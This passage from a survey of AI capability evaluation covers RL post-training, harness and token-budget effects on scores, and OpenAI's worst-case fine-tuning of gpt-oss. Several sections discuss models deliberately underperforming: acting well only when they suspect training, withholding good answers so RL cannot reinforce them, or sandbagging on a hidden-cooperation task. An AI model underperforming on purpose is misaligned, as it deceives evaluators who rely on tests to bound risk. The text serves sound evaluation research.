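However, a gain in pass@128 can come from greater accuracy on operations the model already performs, rather than from a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each operation right 70 percent of the time. It would solve a 10-operation problem within 128 attempts 97 percent of the time, but a 20-operation problem only 10 percent of the time. If training raised its accuracy on each operation to 90 percent, it would almost always solve the longer problem within 128 attempts, and so appear to have crossed a boundary.

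In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data that used a second kind of story. Pretraining included long problems set in the first kind of story but only two-operation problems set in the second. RL then used both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skill to it. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of the second kind, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

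The result shows that RL can build long solutions from short ones, but the model had substantial exposure to short problems before RL. The pretraining data came to 10 billion tokens, so if the 1 percent refers to tokens, the model had seen about 100 million tokens of simple problems in the second setting.

The researchers also compared RL with further training on worked solutions to the 11- to 14-operation problems, using the same total computation. Training mostly on worked solutions was better for problems of that length. For harder problems, using some worked solutions but spending most of the computation on RL was better. That combination beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest group. Worked solutions can therefore prepare a model for RL even when they don't cover the problems it will have to solve.

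### Learning a task with no initial successes

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary pretrained and instruction-tuned model a task it was unlikely to have seen. They based the task on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, both of which are part of a larger benchmark called DELTA.

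In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the test covered all 100 held-out puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate is below about 0.02 percent.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps, then stopped improving while still writing almost no fully correct programs. They then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, or some 350,000 attempts at their usual settings, and then rose suddenly. By the end, the model solved essentially every held-out puzzle.

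The model did this without seeing a correct program from anyone else. The test cases gave it information about which partly correct programs were better, and the puzzles were similar enough that a method for one would probably work for all. But the model went from no observed successes to near-perfect performance on puzzles it had not practised.

Sun and colleagues also tested reusing earlier solutions by saving the model's correct programs and adding up to three of the most recent to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden improvement came earlier, but the model then learned more slowly than it did without the saved programs. They think it slowed because those programs were off-policy. When they also let the model see which test cases it had failed and continue writing, the improvement came even earlier, but training became less stable.

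The model also learned the target puzzles without partial rewards when it first practised on a related family of puzzles that also involved matching patterns of colours. Practising on about equally difficult puzzles that involved comparing numbers didn't help.

The recipe failed on a harder family called PREPEND. Partial rewards slightly raised the share of test cases passed, but the model never wrote a correct program. The model had initially solved no problems in either PREPEND or the family it went on to learn, so its initial success rate did not predict which one it could learn.

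### Combining skills a model already has

Several groups have trained models on separate skills and then tested whether RL teaches them to combine those skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with functions that transform strings. They report that RL taught models to handle combinations of functions that the starting model could not, and describe this as learning new skills by composing old ones.

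*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) narrows down when this happens. If a model had learned the separate skills well enough, its RL-trained version still outperformed it at up to 512 attempts. But a model fine-tuned directly on combined tasks matched its RL-trained version within 32 attempts. RL added little in that case because the fine-tuning had already taught the model the combinations.

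Models that learn two skills separately cannot always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the DELTA researchers, models often scored above 69 percent on each of two mathematical skills after RL, yet almost always failed when a problem needed both. DELTA reports a more encouraging result for programs that simulate bouncing balls. A model that had practised separately on moving containers and on gravity could often handle both together. On three such combinations, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent.

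Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can join two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect the skills. Even in programming, the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed an entirely different approach, such as finding a starting position from which the ball would repeat its path forever.

Training on combined problems seems to help more than training on the parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills was often not enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored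 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after reinforcement learning on single problems.

Part of that gain may again come from greater reliability. If the three problems in a chain were equally hard and independent, raising success on each from about 74 to 89 percent would be enough to produce the gain. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the effect of length from that of structure. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After RL, the models could use arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned balanced arrangements first and remained weak on some lopsided ones of the same depth, so the number of steps alone did not determine what they could solve.

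In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show that models with the same score before RL can respond very differently to it. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model learned only to work forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random.

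All three models scored about 80 percent on short problems. After RL on longer ones, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only model at about 50 percent. The model with both methods reached at least 95 percent, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. RL made the known methods more accurate but did not produce a new one in any of these models. A tester could not have predicted from the initial scores which model would improve the most.

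### How closely these cases resemble natural gaps

Password-locked models are easier to unlock than many natural cases would be. Greenblatt and colleagues usually train a model's strong behaviour on the task they will later test, and then lock the model, so that behaviour is complete and ready to use. They caution that a naturally hidden ability might be much less prominent in the model, and might depend on context in ways more complicated than the presence or absence of a password. They consider their results less informative about accidental failures to show an ability than about deliberate ones.

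The training experiments on hard mathematics support this caution. If a single lock had caused all the failures of Setlur and colleagues' Llama model, training on a few correct solutions should have restored its performance on the other problems. But even after fine-tuning on a solution to every problem, followed by RL, the model did far worse than with PrefixRL. Its failures look more like the result of many separate difficulties than of a single lock.

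Deliberate underperformance could also be harder to remove than a planted lock. Taylor and colleagues note that a model which reasons about its situation might perform well only when it suspects it is being trained. It could also avoid good answers so consistently that RL has none to reinforce, which would have the same effect as Greenblatt and colleagues' random-token lock. But if a model has to reason about when to underperform, its written reasoning might reveal that the underperformance is deliberate. Both locked models in the audit came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, so even the results for planted locks may not hold for other models.

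Zhang, Neubig and Yue know exactly what their models were trained on, but their synthetic tasks have a different weakness, in that the models are tiny and do only artificial arithmetic. A large model has been trained on text about most subjects, and nobody can list its component skills or say how well it has learned each one. A rule that RL works when the component skills are present is therefore difficult to apply to a large model in advance.

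Sun and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary practice because it uses a real pretrained model, but this makes the source of the ability less certain. The puzzles used a new language, but finding a pattern in a sequence is a standard programming exercise that was surely in the model's training data, so RL may have taught the model to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. The method also depended on partial credit from test cases, which isn't available for mathematics problems marked only on the final answer.

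## What this means for evaluations of frontier models

Someone testing a new commercial model has a set of tasks, a budget and a score, but no password to enter and no full list of what the model was trained on. How they should interpret the score depends on who will use the model.

Most users run a model in the developer's product and take its first answer. A determined user can pay for hundreds of attempts, build a scaffold, or write a program to check the results. Someone who has the weights can also train the model, for instance on correct solutions to similar tasks. These three kinds of user can get very different results from the same model, so an evaluator needs a separate measurement for each kind.

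| Question | Measurement | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do now? | Success on the first attempt, with the usual software and settings | More attempts or a better scaffold might succeed |
| What could a user get from it? | Success at rising budgets with a good scaffold, and pass@k if the user can check answers | Training might succeed |
| What could someone who can train it get? | Success on new tasks after training, including training on stored solutions | Better data or training methods might succeed |

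### One model with two kinds of software

Even measurements of what a model does now can differ depending on the software used to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a score of 60 percent does not mean that the model completed 60 percent of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's flagship model under two *harnesses*, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves.

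The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows the score at four reasoning levels and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
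|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness gives the model any information about how to win the games. The Provider Adapter mainly lets the model keep its earlier thinking, so the model must already have had the ability to win. The Provider Adapter also cost less than the other harness at every setting.

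OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

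OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products, which is the right choice for predicting what its customers will get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to test every company's model the same way, and it now publishes both scores. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

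Strands Agents says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent, but as the vendor it has an interest in reporting large gains.

### More tokens and more attempts

The token budget in an evaluation can matter as much as the software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average.

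A test with only one or two attempts could easily have recorded a failure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no successes, however many attempts it allowed.

Ten attempts also give a very rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The Decoder reports that a later version of the same model succeeded 6 times out of 10, which is compatible with 26 to 88 percent. The ranges overlap so much that these counts alone don't show that the later version was better. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended network.

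A larger token budget helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five tests outside cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 of the problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

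The models could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how good it was). In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, from the first submission to the best result.

| Test | Without feedback | With feedback |
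|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on the first two tests. A user who can check answers may therefore get much more out of a model than one who can't, but this depends on the task. The column without feedback also overstates what a user who can't check answers would get, because it counts a task as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests. On HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

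Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a fixed limit can hide progress. AISI measures a model's *time horizon* on cybersecurity tasks, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes tasks of that length 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI gave as 12 hours. The trend in time horizon for models released over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

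Users pay for a model's tokens and its tool use, so the best score at any price may be a poor guide to what is practical. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) therefore compares security agents at fixed levels of spending, counting both.

Evaluations with large token budgets can still miss rare successes. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each condition and, to rule out luck, counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts solved it. A task that a model solves 10 percent of the time would pass that test only 8 percent of the time. The rule is sensible for judging what a user can rely on. But PrefixRL needs only one correct solution per problem to begin, so a person with the weights might train on the single success that this rule discounts.

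### What an upper limit assumes

A successful attempt shows that a model can do at least that much. AISI makes the same point about budgets: a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an upper bound, a level the model will not exceed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer must assume to claim one.

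Evaluators usually can't test the harm itself. They choose a safer task that resembles it, try to get the model to perform as well as possible, and use the result to estimate how much harm the model could do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two ways the estimate could be too low. People might get better performance from the model than the testers did, or the model might perform better in real use than in the test, for example because it underperformed on purpose during testing.

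The argument works for people only if the testers have at least as much labour and skill as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research thinks a team of 100 full-time contractors would outmatch the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. But it doubts that any team can stand in for the whole research community, which will keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. It therefore limits the claim to fixed conditions and recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve.

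Repeating the evaluation works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a worse result. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can apply a new method to it. For example, a team that had tested Setlur and colleagues' Llama model with ordinary RL, or with SFT followed by RL, would have estimated a limit far below what PrefixRL then achieved starting from the same weights.

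A developer worried that a model is deliberately underperforming can train it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. According to Redwood Research, this sets an upper limit on the model's capability only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks, and if training then removes the behaviour. Suppose the developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. The model might underperform on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another model. If that task is in the test set, training on the first five might not stop the underperformance.

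Human demonstrations are another weak point, because they expose underperformance only if people do the task at least as well as the model can. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on a test of research engineering checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to copy people might give up a strategy that suits it better. RL avoids this problem, but it can reward only what the model tries, and a model might avoid trying its best strategies.

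Researchers can test their methods on models deliberately trained to hide a capability, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Redwood Research points out that this shows only whether training recovers a level of performance that somebody has already observed. For a new frontier model, nobody knows what full performance would be.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate such a limit before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The unmodified model stayed below the thresholds for "High" capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous test of an open model must cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

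For the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own RL methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

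For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and internal question sets. Its scores rose considerably on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, on one of four tests and lower on the other three.

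For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. They used a separate set to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where the score rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

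Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on stored solutions from an internal precursor of o3, which had solved some of the easier challenges. This didn't improve its results on the professional challenges. They suspected that the solutions were too unlike what gpt-oss would write, so they had it reword them before training, but that didn't help either.

This is evidence against the idea that correct solutions from a stronger model will always bring out a large hidden ability. However, SFT on whole traces also did badly in Setlur and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Wallace and colleagues don't include practice from partway through a solution in their list of methods for cybersecurity. Such practice might help agents that fail mostly because they manage time poorly and give up early, since it would start them closer to the end of a task, but nobody has shown that it does.

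More attempts would have raised the score as well. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They think this many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with rival models that they had not trained further, so they underestimate what an adversary could do with those rivals. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little risk. But they warn that a series of releases could each add little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

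### What outside reviewers could check

Repeating the training would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside organisations to review its methods instead. One of them was METR (2025), which tests frontier models. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented.

Several of the recommendations concern problems that also appear in the research on mathematics. METR asked OpenAI to report refusals separately from failures of ability, to show how scores changed with more computation, and to train on data more like ProtocolQA, the test about mistakes in laboratory procedures. That test mattered more than usual because o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests. OpenAI added training data in which o3 had inserted mistakes into real procedures. It also found that an earlier version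 of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it reran every model on a corrected version.

METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would class a model as High. According to the passage METR quotes from the Preparedness Framework, test results inform this decision, which also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that training changed the model's scores, but not how close the scores came to a level that would have led to a different decision.

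The review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. The review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR was not asked to consider better-funded groups. For instance, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

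### Who has solutions, a checker and the weights

To train a model on correct solutions, a person needs weights they can change, some solutions to start with, and a way to tell whether new attempts succeed. Few people have all three for a dangerous task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluations of open models need a more detailed description of possible attackers, and it would be useful to include these requirements in that description.

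Cybersecurity is the field most similar to mathematics, because an answer to a challenge can be checked against the hidden text and people publish solutions. Wallace and colleagues had to block every website they could find with write-ups of their challenges, to stop the model from looking up the answers. An adversary could use the same websites as training data. However, real attacks are harder to check than practice challenges, and McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that feedback from a checker can matter a great deal on some tasks.

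In biology, a model can practise on written questions, but written answers are only a proxy for laboratory work, which may be slow and expensive to check. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. If only an expert can write the solutions, training on them shows what an expert could build, and a novice would benefit only if the expert then shared the model.

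Most outsiders can't train a closed model this way without stealing its weights, but the developer has the weights, the computing power and often a large stock of correct solutions. Testing a model after such training therefore also indicates what the developer's next version may do after fairly little further work.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who relies on unaided attempts can miss an ability that rarely shows but later emerges as people use the model. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, 500 test attempts will probably produce no correct solution, but people who make a million attempts can expect about 100. They can keep and copy these solutions, so the stock grows with use, and collecting them gets cheaper as the price of computation falls. Even an accurate unaided score may therefore be a poor guide to what someone could train the same weights to do a year later.

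Training on solutions can also overstate what a model could already do. If the solutions contain a method the model lacked, a high score afterwards partly reflects what the model learned from them. In the sandbagging audit, even models that hid nothing improved after training on a single transcript. An evaluator who treats every such gain as hidden ability would overestimate how dangerous almost any model was before the training.

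For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether training brought out an ability or taught it, because an adversary who already has the solutions and the weights is equally dangerous either way. But an adversary who has the solution to a task doesn't need a model to solve it again. The model adds danger only if it can solve tasks for which the adversary has no solution, so the relevant score is the one on new tasks.

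Whether a capability comes from the model or from the solutions it was trained on matters more when an evaluator wants to know what this particular model adds. If an older public model does just as well after the same training, the capability comes mostly from the solutions, and withholding the new model would achieve little. The source also matters for predicting what happens without outside solutions. A model that needs only its own rare successes can improve using only computation and a way to check its answers.

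### A protocol with training

These considerations suggest a way to test a model on tasks that a program can check. Before seeing any results, the evaluator decides which user of the model to imitate, how much computation that person could use, and what score would change the decision. Otherwise the evaluator could easily choose the amount of computation that gives the more convenient answer.

The evaluator first tests the model without further training, using the software its users would have and several token budgets, and reports its first-attempt success rate and pass@k. For a task with no successes, the report should also give the highest success rate consistent with the failures at 95 percent confidence, which is 45 percent after the five attempts common in tests of agents. It should count refusals, broken tool calls and attempts that ran out of tokens separately.

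The evaluator then trains the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks and tests it on the others. If the tasks are split at random, some test tasks may need nearly the same solution as a training task, and the model could succeed by copying. Keeping whole types of task out of training makes copying harder, but training may then fail to bring out an ability that the model hides only on those types, which is the risk that Redwood Research describes. Using both kinds of split would show how far the improvement spreads.

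Evaluators need to train the model several times, each time from the same starting weights. One run uses ordinary RL with no stored solutions, another uses the model's own rare successes, and a third uses solutions from a stronger model or from people. If there is time, they should also have the model practice finishing partial solutions, since imitation alone can miss much of the hidden capability. As a control, they should give the same training to a weaker model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability.

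The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. They give success on new tasks with a single attempt.

| Training | Model under test | Weaker control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| RL without stored solutions | 5% | 1% |
| On its own rare solutions | 30% | No solutions found |
| On a stronger model's solutions | 45% | 38% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would call the model nearly incapable. The model reached 30 percent with help from only a checker, which is the best evidence that the ability was within easy reach. The 45 percent is weaker evidence of this, because the solutions used in training can teach the skill to a model that lacked it. The control, a weaker model, reached 38 percent from the same solutions, so an adversary who has them could already get most of the benefit from that model.

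Confirming the remaining 7-point difference would require a large test. With 100 new tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 740 tasks, or fewer if the evaluator compares the two models task by task.

If the control learns nothing from the solutions, that does not prove that the model under test already had the skill. The control may simply be too small to use them, as the small Qwen model was with much of what its scaffold produced. A control of about the same size from an earlier generation would be better than a tiny one. Evaluators should also use a separate set of tasks to choose the best version from each training run, as Wallace and colleagues did, to avoid inflating the result.

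Long tasks are the hardest to test in this way. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 500 attempts at a task like The Last Ones would use 50 billion tokens. With only ten attempts, an evaluator cannot rule out a substantial success rate or collect many solutions to train on. Measuring partial progress gives more information for the same money. If a model completes each of 32 independent steps 90 percent of the time, it finishes the whole sequence in about 3 percent of attempts, so ten attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 96 percent, the model finishes in 27 percent of attempts. An evaluator who starts the model at different points in the task and measures each stage could see that such an improvement was achievable, even if every full attempt had failed.
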